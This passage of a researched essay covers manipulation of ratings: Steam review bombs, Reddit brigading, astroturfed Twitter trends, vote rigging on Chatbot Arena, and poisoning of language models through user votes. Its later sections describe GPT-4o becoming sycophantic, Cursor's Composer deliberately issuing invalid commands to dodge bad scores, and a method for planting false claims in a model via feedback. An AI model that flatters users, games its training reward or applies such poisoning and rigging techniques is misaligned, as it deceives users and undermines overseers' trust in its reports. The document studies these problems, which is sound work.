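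By this standard, Valve would probably have excluded the campaign against Spore, which gave review bombing its name. The rule also fits poorly with Valve's advice to developers, which accepts business practices as a fair subject for a review. One person's complaint about DRM counts toward the score in a quiet week, but not if thousands of people make the same complaint together and Valve marks the period, so a larger protest may affect the score less than a smaller one.

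A wave of positive reviews for the 2014 game Assassin's Creed Unity raised the same question. After fire damaged Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris in April 2019, the publisher Ubisoft pledged money for the reconstruction and gave the game, which contains a detailed model of the building, away through its own shop. The praise followed on Steam, where the game was still for sale.

Valve's *Positive "Review Bombs"* explains why the company left these reviews in the score. The number of players had risen along with the number of reviews, as it does after a sale or an update, whereas many negative campaigns show no such increase. Valve's staff also read a large sample of the reviews. Some mentioned the cathedral or the giveaway, but most looked like ordinary players' reviews, including some from people who had given up on the game at launch and now enjoyed an improved version.

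The staff could not decide whether the game had become better. It may have been worth more because it now contained the best virtual copy of the undamaged cathedral, or players may just have felt grateful to Ubisoft. In Valve's view, news of a developer's political convictions would not normally belong in a game's score, but news that a studio had laid off the team running an online game probably would, because it affects what the buyer will get.

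In the end Valve did nothing, mainly because the decision made no practical difference. The wave of reviews had raised the game's lifetime score from 59.7% to 61%, and Steam labels both scores "Mixed". Valve admitted that its definition of a review bomb, which referred only to lowering a score, might be wrong.

Valve had also marked the 16 waves of praise in Ribeiro's original list, which is evidence that it does not object only to criticism. Many of these waves involved platform incentives or commissioned reviews, which differ from spontaneous gratitude. But the case shows how much depends on Valve's judgement about motives and future customers, on which reasonable people could disagree.

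Marking the largest episode in Ribeiro's data is harder to defend. In 2023 players posted about 100,000 reviews of War Thunder during a marked period of 44 days, roughly a third of the reviews in the 89 episodes. They were protesting against changes that made some items much harder to obtain without paying, which would probably affect a future player's enjoyment. The reviews were an accurate warning when people wrote them, though Valve might reply that they no longer described the game after the developer soon reversed the changes. Because War Thunder is free to play, requiring reviewers to buy the game could not have limited the protest.

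In September 2026 Turkish players review-bombed the strategy game Hearts of Iron IV after its official chat server banned a user whose profile picture showed Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. The game received more negative reviews in one day than on any other since its release in 2016, and Valve marked them as off-topic. The dispute had nothing to do with how the game plays, but Steamworks lists the experience of belonging to a game's community among the valid subjects for a review, and the players were complaining about that experience.

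Researchers face similar problems when they label individual reviews. *A NLP Approach to "Review Bombing" in Metacritic PC Videogames User Ratings* (2024) gives examples of both review bombing and ordinary criticism. One reviewer in the review-bombing group says they have come to help lower the score. Another in that group objects to DRM and to a company that sells endless expansions, yet a review that calls a developer greedy is labelled ordinary criticism. A program trained on such labels would learn the researchers' view of which complaints are legitimate, along with whatever really distinguishes a campaign.

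*Defusing the Bomb* also describes a 2024 study by Schuff, Mudambi and Wang, who measured review bombing of films and television by the gap between critics' and users' scores on Metacritic. Bombed titles had shorter, more negative reviews that were more often unrelated to the work. On Steam, by contrast, reviews from marked periods were about as long as others, and roughly 70% of each group had fewer than 100 characters. The gap in Metacritic scores may not always reflect review bombing, because the public sometimes honestly dislikes what critics admire.

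### How long the effects last

In 2017, Valve found that a bombed game's score generally returned to its earlier level, GameSpot reports, which implied that later buyers were about as happy as earlier ones. When a score did not fully recover, Valve concluded that the problem reviewers had complained about had affected later buyers too. Whether the developer had given in to the protesters made little difference to the score afterwards.

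This supports the idea of waiting to see how people vote once the crowd has left. The test works best when it counts only recent votes, since a lifetime average may stay low only because of the campaign's old votes. Mario Kart World's user score on Metacritic fell from 8.3 to as low as 7.0 within days of a June 2025 update that changed how the game selects courses for online races, and it has not recovered. That could reflect lasting disappointment, old protest votes or both. Monthly averages would help to distinguish between these explanations.

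Ribeiro's data also show sharp peaks of negativity in otherwise stable histories, and 87.6% of these episodes started more than a year after release. But Valve had marked these periods as off-topic, and it would be much less likely to mark a lasting fall in quality that way. The pattern is therefore weak evidence of how often a sudden drop in ratings becomes permanent.

Negative reviews from a campaign can also mix with reviews about a different complaint. Players bombed Grand Theft Auto V in the summer of 2017, after its publisher, Take-Two, acted against a popular tool for modifying the game. When PCGamesN looked at the page some months later, both scores were still "Mixed", but many of the recent reviews were about the game's system for detecting cheats. A site that had discounted all negative reviews since the summer as lingering effects of the campaign would have missed the newer complaint.

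### Sales and visibility

Review bombs do not seem to affect sales much, although the evidence is thin. Steamworks reports that Valve has seen no correlation between review bombs and purchasing behaviour. Valve has excellent sales data, but it does not publish the comparison, and it has an interest in reassuring developers. Total Gaming Network pointed out that Grand Theft Auto V was still second in the research firm NPD's August 2017 sales chart, shortly after players had bombed it. However, the game was one of the best-selling of its decade, so it is a poor guide to how a review bomb would affect an unknown game. Nobody can say how many copies Grand Theft Auto V would have sold without the campaign.

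Review bombing affects a game's visibility on Steam mainly when it pushes the share of positive reviews below 40%. Steam boosts games in some of its lists according to their review category, and Valve explained in its post on Assassin's Creed Unity that the boost is much the same for every category from "Mixed" upwards but drops sharply below that cut-off. A "Mixed" game gets over 500% more boost than a "Mostly Negative" one, though Valve describes even the larger boost as small compared with other factors. At the time, 71.7% of titles were at or above the cut-off.

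A fall from 90% to 60% therefore has no effect on a game in these lists, while a fall from 42% to 38% removes most of the boost. The second game needs more protection, although its score fell much less. Making scores change more slowly would most help games just above the cut-off, especially new ones with few reviews. Valve could also reduce the harm without slowing the score, by making the boost decline gradually instead of dropping at 40%.

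### Protest and misuse

The best argument for review bombing is that it gives customers some leverage after a company has taken their money. The Next Web (2019) argued that people could use review bombs for good, shortly before Valve announced that it would exclude them. Several companies have backed down after such protests. According to PCGamesN, negative reviews hit the game Skyrim in 2015 when its publisher and Valve introduced paid modifications, and the companies soon cancelled the scheme and refunded buyers. In January 2024 the publisher Capcom temporarily withdrew a new DRM system that had made Resident Evil Revelations run worse. The much larger protest over Helldivers 2 that year also ended in a reversal.

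When a company gives in to a protest, it is hard to tell how much the reviews contributed, because angry customers usually also complain on forums, ask for refunds and attract press coverage. Take-Two's dispute over modifications to Grand Theft Auto V ended with a promise to leave single-player ones alone, but PCGamesN was unsure whether the review bomb had caused this. Successful protests are also more memorable than those that companies ignored.

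For some customers, reviews may be the only effective way to reach a developer. Chinese players review-bombed Nier: Automata in 2017 to demand a translation, and many of the players who protested against Slay the Spire II in 2026 were in China, where they had few ways to contact the developers. Low scores in such cases are important to Chinese buyers but of little use to English-speaking ones. Separate scores for each language would serve both groups better than using one average or excluding everyone's reviews.

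The argument against review bombing is that scores are supposed to inform buyers about a product, but campaigns often punish it for something else. Players review-bombed Borderlands 2 over where its sequel would be sold. According to Ribeiro, campaigns hit five of CD Projekt Red's games in 2022, including one from 2015, after the Polish company took a public position on Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Of the 89 episodes in the data, 38 occurred in 2022, and the war is a plausible reason.

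Campaigns can also be part of harassment. Cast members and developers of The Last of Us Part II received death threats alongside the low scores. In 2019 Chinese players review-bombed Devotion, a horror game from a Taiwanese studio, because a poster in it mocked President Xi Jinping. The studio removed the poster almost immediately, but the bad reviews continued and the studio withdrew the game from sale. The pressure worked, as it did against paid modifications, so a campaign's success doesn't show that its cause was good.

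Much of this conflict arises because protesters use the review score to send a message to a company, while buyers use it to judge whether they will enjoy the product. A histogram lets a site show the protest without deciding whether it belongs in the score. Valve excludes some reviews from the score but leaves them readable. Excluding them is a reasonable compromise when the complaint is about a developer's politics, but it serves buyers poorly when the complaint is about the product.

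Slay the Spire II suffered at least three review bombs in 2026. Two were about balance changes in a test version. The third began after players learned that one of the game's consultants was Anita Sarkeesian, a media critic whom Gamergate supporters had harassed for years. A rule that automatically discarded every surge of reviews would have treated all three alike, although the first two were about how the game would play.

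## Brigaded votes, trending lists and leaderboards

A review score can stay useful for years, but a list of popular posts would barely change from day to day if it counted old and new votes equally. Such lists are therefore designed to favour recent votes, which makes them easy for small groups to manipulate. Leaderboards, which rank competitors by users' votes, can use votes from a much longer period. One of them, Chatbot Arena, has used two rating methods that differ greatly in how much weight they give older votes.

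### Why the first votes count for most

Reddit hosts thousands of user-run discussion communities, called subreddits. It published the code for its "hot" ranking until 2017 and may have changed the formula since. For a post with more up-votes than down-votes, the published code calculates

*log₁₀(s) + t/45,000*

Here *s* is the post's net score (up-votes minus down-votes) and *t* is the time of posting, in seconds since a fixed date. Posts with the highest totals come first. Since 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a post needs ten times the net score of one posted 12.5 hours later to rank equally with it.

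The logarithm makes a post's first few votes far more valuable than later ones. This table converts nine extra up-votes into the later posting time that would have helped the post equally:

| Net score before | Net score after | Same effect as posting later by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12.5 hours |
| 10 | 19 | 3.5 hours |
| 100 | 109 | 28 minutes |
| 1,000 | 1,009 | 3 minutes |

Reddit counts the author's own vote, so a new post starts at 1, and nine friends can raise it to 10 and give it a 12.5-hour advantage. If the net score is negative, the formula subtracts the logarithm instead, so eleven down-votes take a new post from 1 to −10 and put it 12.5 hours behind.

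The formula gives extra weight to a post's first votes whenever they arrive. But a post with no votes after several hours has usually sunk too far for many people to see, so in practice the votes have to come early.

The logarithm also limits what a large crowd can do. A net score of 10,000 raises a post as much as being 50 hours newer would, only four times the boost from a net score of 10. The advantage is temporary, because a post's net score in effect halves every 3 hours and 46 minutes relative to new posts. This puts posts whose importance becomes clear late at a disadvantage. A post from 25 hours earlier needs a net score of 5,000 to rank level with a fresh post that has 50.

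### What one false vote does

Users often see a score before they vote, and it influences them. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, in *Social influence bias* (2013), measured this on a news site where readers vote comments up or down. They gave randomly chosen comments a single up-vote or down-vote and left others alone for comparison, so differences in quality cannot explain the results. According to MIT News, the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months on a Reddit-like site that the researchers could not name for legal reasons.

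A false up-vote made later positive ratings 32% more likely and raised comments' final ratings by 25% on average, according to the abstract reproduced by The Living Library. A false down-vote had no such lasting effect, because other users tended to correct it. The researchers attribute the herding to both changed opinions and higher turnout. Either kind of false vote made people more likely to vote, and the site's users generally preferred to vote up.

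Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, calls the result path dependence, meaning that a comment's final rating depends partly on which votes came first. Kloft and Laskov's ceiling on displacement assumes that honest votes pull the score back to its original level, but after a false up-vote, honest votes pushed the rating further up. A campaign of praise might therefore move a score more than its own votes would, and a hostile campaign less.

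The size of the herding effect varied by topic, and the effect of one vote may differ from that of a campaign. People can correct a false down-vote only if they see the comment. On a list that works like Reddit's, eleven quick down-votes could bury a new post before enough readers could vote it back up.

### Who brigades on Reddit

The largest study of brigading on Reddit uses comments because the site does not publish who voted. *Community Interaction and Conflict on the Web* (Kumar, Hamilton and colleagues, 2018) analysed 1.8 billion comments from January 2014 to April 2017. It found 137,113 links from posts in one subreddit to discussions in another, among 36,000 communities.

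To tell whether a link had sent people to a discussion, the researchers compared that discussion with a similar one from the same subreddit at about the same time. In the 12 hours after a link appeared, comments from the linking community increased 8.8 times on average, compared with 1.6 times in the similar discussions. The researchers counted any increase above 1.6 times as a mobilisation, and 22,075 links, or 16%, met that standard.

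A program then classified each linking post by whether it was hostile, and labelled 1,809 of the mobilisations negative. Its labels matched those of human judges 80% of the time, so some are probably wrong. Even so, most mobilisations seem to have been harmless, with about 11 neutral or friendly ones for every hostile one. A rule that ignored every sudden influx from another community would mainly exclude people who were just curious.

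Fewer than 1% of communities started 74% of the hostile mobilisations. They usually targeted communities that discussed similar subjects from a different point of view. Very active members tended to post the links, but the members who followed those links to attack were less committed to their home community. Only 17% of the attackers' recent comments were there, compared with 30% for similar members who stayed away. Moderators should therefore be able to catch many mobilisations by watching a few communities and their most active members.

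Moderators removed 20.5% of comments in the targeted discussions, against 0.8% in similar ones. In the month after an attack, the attackers became more active in the community they had raided, while the members who had replied to them or commented alongside them became less active. A system that learned from that community's votes might then detect a shift in the community's opinions that reflected a real change in who was voting.

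Defenders stayed more active when they had argued directly and angrily with the attackers. Kumar and colleagues suggest that fighting back may work better than ignoring a raid. Another possible explanation is that communities with committed members are more likely both to argue and to stay active.

Kumar and colleagues' study could detect only raids that began with a public link. Groups that organise in private chats, or that vote without commenting, would not appear in its figures. *Extracting Inter-community Conflicts in Reddit* (2018), which used 743 million comments from 2016, also describes explicit brigading as hard to detect.

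### Trends made in five minutes

Twitter's list of trending topics reacted even faster than Reddit's ranking. In *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (2019), Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues studied campaigns that pushed slogans and advertisements onto the list in Turkey. Astroturfing means making organised activity look like spontaneous public interest. An operator would use many accounts, some hijacked from real people, to post a keyword at about the same time and delete the posts soon afterwards. In 71% of the cases for which the researchers had exact times, the accounts had deleted all these posts before the keyword reached the list.

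The researchers worked from an archive of 1% of all tweets, which recorded deletions, and a list of Turkish trends going back to 2013. They labelled a sample by hand and noticed that the attackers filled their posts with meaningless strings of dictionary words. They then wrote a simple program to find such posts that were soon deleted. In a test, every trend the program flagged had been manipulated, and it missed about 1% of manipulated trends. The program found 32,895 attacked trends between June 2015 and September 2019, involving 108,682 accounts.

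The researchers recorded the top 50 trends every five minutes from 18 June to 1 September 2019. On an average day, attacks accounted for 47.5% of the keywords that reached Turkey's top five and 19.7% of those that reached the worldwide top ten, although every attack the researchers detected was in Turkey. These figures may be higher than usual because Istanbul repeated its mayoral election during this period, and the Turkish share peaked four days before the vote. However, a 1% sample misses some attacks, which lowers the figures.

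A burst detector, which finds topics that have suddenly grown, is the extreme case of a fast learner. It ignores steady daily popularity, and a few minutes of activity can decide the result. Twitter kept the exact rule for its trending list secret, but it said the list showed what was popular at that moment, and it refreshed the list every five minutes. Keywords pushed by attackers typically reached the list in about five minutes, compared with a median of 63 minutes for other trends.

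A campaign can produce a large share of the posts in such a short period. In 90.6% of cases, posts that soon disappeared made up at least half of those using the keyword before it trended. Medians and trimmed means would not have helped against a share that large. A longer window would have included more ordinary activity on other topics, but it would also have delayed news of events such as earthquakes.

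Another weakness of Twitter's list was that it kept counting deleted posts. Elmas and colleagues recommended penalising a topic for every deleted post. The attackers usually deleted theirs within ten minutes, so recounting after even a short wait would have exposed many of the fakes. The attackers could have responded by leaving the posts up, but then the owners of hijacked accounts would have been more likely to notice. The researchers think Reddit is probably resistant to this trick, because it ranks posts by votes that haven't been withdrawn.

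Once a false trend was on the list, real users often joined in. Attacked keywords that entered the top ten stayed on the list for a median of 105 minutes, compared with 60 for other keywords, although further attacks may have prolonged some of them. In September 2018 attackers promoted a slogan that told Syrians to get out of Turkey. It caused a genuine national controversy. Several academic studies, done after the attackers' posts had gone, treated the slogan as a spontaneous expression of public feeling.

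The researchers reported the problem to Twitter in July 2019 and again in June 2020. Twitter acknowledged the attacks, which were still going on in February 2021. A follow-up, *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023), describes the same method. The bursts usually lasted less than a minute, and the same accounts took part in several attacks.

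### Two kinds of memory on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models by public vote. A user types a request, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Companies advertise their rankings, so they have a reason to want higher ones.

The site opened in 2023 with the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players. After each contest, a competitor's rating changes from *R* to

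*R′ = R + K(S − E)*

where *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *E* is the chance of winning that the two ratings implied beforehand. An unexpected result moves the rating more than an expected one. The step size *K* stays the same however many votes the competitor already has, so recent votes count for more. realcwl, a blog that explains the site's methods, gives the early value of *K* as 4. For evenly matched models, that works out at an effective memory of about 174 votes.

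In December 2023 the site changed to the Bradley–Terry model, as LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by the group that ran it, explains. This method gives each model a strength ξ and assumes that model A beats model B with probability

*e^ξA / (e^ξA + e^ξB)*

A computer then finds the strengths that make the entire record of votes most probable. The order of the votes doesn't matter, so this is a lifetime memory, in which old votes count as much as new ones.

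Suppose a model has won half its contests against opponents with the same rating, and those opponents' ratings stay fixed. In one case, a campaign gives it 100 wins in a row. In the other, the model improves and starts to win 60% of the time, which should eventually raise its rating by 70 points.

| Method | Rise after 100 false wins | Votes to register half of the real improvement |
|---|---|---|
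| Elo with *K* = 4 | 154 points | 120 |
| Bradley–Terry, 1,000 earlier votes | 32 points | 1,020 |
| Bradley–Terry, 10,000 earlier votes | 3.4 points | 10,200 |

LMSYS said it made the change because its Elo ratings fluctuated too much, not to resist campaigns. Elo gives recent votes more weight, so we would expect such fluctuation. With *K* = 4, chance alone gives a rating a typical error of about 19 points, while some neighbouring models on the December 2023 list were only three points apart. LMSYS had already partly addressed this by averaging the Elo results over 1,000 random orderings of the votes. That removed the extra weight on recent votes, so the published Elo ratings were much harder to move than the table suggests.

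LMSYS could count votes from a model's whole lifetime because most of the models did not change. When a company released a new version, the site could rate it as a separate competitor. LMSYS separated two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 whose votes it had previously combined, and their ratings were 49 points apart. Starting a new record avoids the long delay in the table's last column, provided somebody knows that the product has changed. LMSYS acknowledged that companies can alter the models they host without notice.

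New entries are also the easiest for a campaign to move, because they have few votes. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard. If people voted on it before its public release, its score stays preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena may also show new models to users more often, which produces a reliable score sooner but gives a campaign more chances to vote on them.

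### How many false votes change a rank

All published tests of vote rigging on Chatbot Arena are simulations using copies of its voting records. In January 2025, the site's operators knew of no real attempt to manipulate the ranking.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues used records of about 1.7 million votes in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025). They showed that anonymity gives little protection, because a program could usually recognise which model had written an answer. They then calculated that moving one of the top five models by one place would take between 163 and 3,125 false votes, and under 1,000 in six of the eight cases. Models near the bottom, which had fewer votes, needed between 126 and 259.

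These numbers are tiny compared with 1.7 million, but each model's rating depends mainly on its own contests. The top five models had between 14,500 and 77,500 votes each, and the false votes came to between 0.7% and 6.4% of the target's total. Fewer false votes are needed when the next model's rating is close, so 322 were enough to raise the fifth-placed model to fourth, although it already had 47,703 votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing three well-chosen votes in every 100,000 could change the top of the ranking.

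Random pairing makes such a campaign more laborious because the target seldom appears. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes but about 206,000 conversations. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a campaign can also help its target by voting when the target is absent. A Bradley–Terry fit links all the ratings, so votes on other models can lower the ratings of the target's rivals. With 20,000 false votes, about 1.2% of the record, this approach raised models by roughly ten places on average, compared with four for a campaign that voted only on the target. A few hundred votes were sometimes enough for a smaller gain.

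Min and colleagues also added up to 100,000 ordinary votes cast during the campaign, but this reduced the attackers' gain by only about one place on average. A small effect is to be expected, because the added votes barely changed the campaign's share of such a long voting record.

A larger voting record makes a leaderboard harder to manipulate, but the protection is limited. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested a record of about 100,000 votes and found that false votes amounting to under 2% of the total were enough to gain two or three places. In further tests, the number of false votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the record, as Kloft and Laskov's formula for unlimited memory predicts for small displacements. Arena's main text leaderboard now has more than 5 million votes, but its leaderboards for code and search have only about 100,000.

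### Defences and their costs

Chatbot Arena already detected bots and limited how often people could vote. Huang and colleagues worked with the site on further measures, including logins and more tests to block automated users. They estimated that attacking a site with no defences would cost about $440, nearly all of it to build the program that recognises models. Requiring accounts makes each false vote more expensive but may deter people who prefer to vote anonymously.

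Some other defences in these studies examine the votes. Min and colleagues found that suspending users who kept giving the same response removed 80% of what attackers gained from one simple strategy. Comparing each user's votes with normal voting caught several other strategies, but attackers could avoid detection by behaving more like ordinary users. Huang and colleagues tried publishing slightly inaccurate ratings, so that anyone who copied the public ranking would reveal themselves. This worked better when the ratings were less accurate, but everyone else then saw larger errors too.

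Min and colleagues also tried discarding votes that contradicted the existing ratings. The strictest version ignored wins by models with less than a 30% chance of winning, yet campaigns still gained six or seven places. Like Kloft and Laskov's radius, this filter also rejects honest votes. If a model beat a stronger rival a quarter of the time, those wins would not count, and a model that had greatly improved would have difficulty raising its rating.

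Checking that every vote is honest would not stop a group from steering a leaderboard. In Fleisig and colleagues' simulations, a group could raise a model by up to 15 places just by asking the kinds of questions it answered well and voting for the better answer. They suggest sorting questions into groups and giving each group equal weight, which limits the effect of a flood of similar questions, as daily averages do for a flood of ratings. It has a similar drawback, since a rare kind of question would count as much as a common one.

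A company could also submit extra models that its own model beats more reliably than its rivals do. This raised some models by up to 15 places, and combining it with selected questions raised one by 45. Giving less weight to wins by low-ranked models cut the largest gain from extra submissions to eight places, but the average gain rose from 2.74 places to 2.81.

Arena's *FAQ* confirms that the site still uses Bradley–Terry ratings and that a vote counts only if the user cast it before seeing the models' names. It also invites people to vote as often as they like. Arena later began to show the range of ranks each model could plausibly have next to its exact rank. A gain of one place looks less impressive beside a range of five places, which may reduce the incentive to cheat. But the range allows only for chance, and false votes narrow it just as honest ones do.

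## Language models trained on users' ratings

Chatbot companies train their language models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, but a vote usually takes weeks or months to affect what other people see. The delay gives staff a chance to examine the new model before release. However, it does not limit how much a vote counts during training, and recent experiments suggest that a language model can learn a false claim from a share of votes far too small to noticeably change an average rating.

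### From a vote to a changed model

Each vote gives the developer a record of a request, the model's answer and the user's rating. Many developers use these records to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate any answer. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model also scores answers that nobody has voted on, a campaign's votes could affect answers its members never saw.

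Developers can also train the language model on the votes directly. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, an MIT study of false votes, set out two common methods. Both start from the quantity

*r = log(p/p₀)*

where *p* is the probability that the model now gives to an answer and *p₀* is the probability before training. For a single vote, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) adjusts the model to reduce

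*1 − σ(fβ[r − z])*

Here *f* is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, *z* measures how far the model has drifted overall, and β controls how closely training keeps the model to its starting point. Training therefore makes an answer more likely after a thumbs-up and less likely after a thumbs-down. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs two answers to the same request, and increases *r* for the one the user preferred relative to the other.

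Most companies train their models on users' ratings in batches. OpenAI released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in the year after its launch in May 2024, or about one every ten weeks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before each release, including automated tests, conversations with expert staff, safety tests and a trial with a small number of users. In the terms used for simpler learners, a batch update combines a delay with an update threshold that depends on human judgement.

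### Updates within hours

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, updates its models much faster. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept or ignore. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next one. Most other providers, they write, release a new model every few months.

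In their simplified version of the scoring, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 and a rejected one loses 0.25. If users accept a suggestion with probability *p*, showing it earns 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 25%. Training therefore teaches the model to show nothing when acceptance is unlikely. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

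According to Daily Dose of Data Science, Cursor extended the approach to Composer, a model for longer programming tasks, and described the system in March 2026. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, says the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours. The training signals include whether users keep Composer's edits and whether they send a dissatisfied reply. In a trial, users kept edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

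These signals come from people doing their own work, so they take more effort to fake than a click on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Tab also handles over 400 million requests a day, so a group would need about 330,000 requests to make up 1% of a two-hour cycle. Neither post reports a campaign against the models.

Composer's training went wrong twice without an organised group's involvement. Cursor discarded training examples that contained invalid commands, so Composer learned to issue one deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task, which avoided a bad score. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it did not write. Cursor noticed the second problem through monitoring and changed the scoring. Each new version must pass automated tests before release, but these can catch only the kinds of failure they were designed to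 measure.

### BlenderBot 3 and the trolls

Meta released the chatbot BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022, aiming to improve it using their feedback. Users could vote on each message and give a reason for a thumbs-down. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) cited Microsoft's Tay as an example of what hostile users could do, and explained in a footnote that they would train the chatbot in "successive large batches" and not during conversations.

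Within days of BlenderBot 3's release, Fortune (2022) reported that the bot was displaying antisemitic stereotypes and repeating false claims about a stolen election. Users' votes almost certainly played no part. Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), which the company updated after the criticism, describes the 70,000 conversations collected so far as data Meta planned to use later. The offensive replies must have come from the bot's earlier training, from web pages it searched or from the conversation in progress. Microsoft never published enough about Tay's updates to rule out learning in this way.

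BlenderBot 3 learned some things immediately. If a user mentioned having a black cat, it could store the fact and refer to it later in their conversation. That memory was separate from the training that would change the bot for everyone, so a user who told it nonsense mainly spoiled their own conversation.

For the slower kind of learning, Meta's researchers needed a way to separate useful feedback from sabotage. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a test in which a small language model learns to tell safe messages from unsafe ones. Each experiment trained the model on 200 labelled messages from simulated users, who supplied about ten each. Half of the users were "helpers", who labelled everything correctly, and the other half were "trolls", who reversed 80% of their labels in the main experiment.

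The trained model misclassified 4% of messages when all the users were helpers and 31% when half were trolls. The researchers tried to reduce the trolls' effect by cross-validation. They split the data into parts, trained a model on all but one part, and compared its predictions with the users' labels in the remaining part. They could then discard the labels that disagreed with the predictions, the users who disagreed too often, or both.

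| Method | Error with helpers only | Error with 50% trolls |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 4% | 31% |
| Discard suspicious users | 6% | 23% |
| Discard suspicious labels | 5% | 19% |
| Discard both | 5% | 12% |
| Perfect removal of troll data | 4% | 8% |

Combining the two filters works best because somebody who gives one false label has probably given others. However, only 54% of the examples the combined filter removed in the main experiment were troll examples, so it also threw away a lot of usable data. When there were no trolls, it raised the error only slightly, from 4% to 5%.

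The filters failed against what Ju and colleagues call "gaslight trolls", who submit only subtle unsafe messages and label them all safe. Without filtering, these trolls raised the error to 21%. None of the methods lowered it, and the combined filter raised it to 28%. The researchers point out that the data contained no correctly labelled messages of this kind. The helpers' honest labels were for more ordinary messages, so the model had little to compare the false labels with.

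Real users were less destructive than the simulated ones. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, used the feedback to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x. By then Meta had over 353,000 conversations and 155,000 items of feedback. An automatic classifier flagged around 30% of participants for sending toxic messages or trying to provoke the bot. Much of their feedback still seemed genuine. Paid reviewers agreed with 81% of their thumbs-up ratings, compared with 92% of those from other users.

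Filtering out unreliable users raised the accuracy of a reward model trained on users' votes only slightly, from 80.7% to 82.0%. Replacing the users' 94,428 votes with 22,928 ratings from paid reviewers raised it to 88.8%, and combining those ratings with the filtered votes gave 89.2%. A company that can afford some independent ratings may gain more from them than from a better filter.

Reviewers rated 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's responses good, against 85.3% for the original BlenderBot 3. The researchers published these results in June 2023, ten months after the original launched. That gave them plenty of time to look for sabotage, but users who had reported a real fault in August 2022 waited a long time for a fix. The deployment is weak evidence about organised campaigns because the researchers identified hostile individuals but did not report any organised group.

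### GPT-4o learns to flatter

The best-known failure of training on users' votes began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT markedly sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. No organised campaign was involved. According to OpenAI, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

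The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting flattery. Users' votes sometimes favour agreeable answers, which probably amplified the shift. The company said ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations was also a factor in some cases. It has not published an experiment that isolates the effect of the votes.

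A simple example with invented numbers shows how a modest new signal could have a large effect. Suppose that a flattering answer scores 0.1 lower than a frank one on the main reward signal, but 0.2 higher on users' votes. If votes have a weight of *w* and the main signal has the rest, the flattering answer's advantage is

*0.2w − 0.1(1 − w)*

which is negative when *w* is below one third and positive above it. At a weight of 30% training favours the frank answer, and at 40% it favours flattery. Small changes to several weights can therefore reverse what the model learns, even if no user has changed their mind.

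Nobody had organised the users. They each rewarded answers they liked, and enough of them shared a preference to produce a consistent signal. A check for fake accounts would have found nothing to remove, and using medians or trimmed means would have preserved the majority's preference. The ratings were sincere, but they recorded immediate reactions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

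OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy, its automated tests looked good, and people in the trial seemed to like the new version. But the trial partly measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same kind of signal the model had just been trained to earn, so it was poor independent evidence that the update was an improvement.

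OpenAI corrected the mistake much faster than it could have trained a new model. The release finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the company had concluded that the model was behaving badly. Late that night it changed the standing instructions ChatGPT receives with each conversation, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later said concerns about a model's personality or honesty could block a release even when user trials went well.

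### One user and a false claim

Hillel and colleagues studied deliberate manipulation by a user with no special access, who can choose what to ask and how to vote but cannot write the model's answers. The attacker in their study asks in a way that makes the model give a false answer some of the time, then votes for that answer whenever it appears. If the company later trains on those votes, the model may become more likely to give the false answer to other people.

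They tested this mainly on Zephyr-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. The standard training set contained 2,000 items: 200 from the simulated attacker and 1,800 from a public collection of ordinary feedback. At a minute per vote, one person could cast 200 votes in under three and a half hours. The researchers assembled the votes themselves and did not attack a public service.

One set of false claims concerned invented animals. Before training, the model chose the false claim in 5% of multiple-choice questions. After KTO training on the attacker's votes, it chose the false claim in 51% of them, or 65% when the attacker's requests also included the question that later users would ask. Each question had two options, so random guessing would give 50%. The 51% result could therefore mean that training removed the model's caution without teaching it much about the animals. The 65%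 result is better evidence that the model learned the claims.

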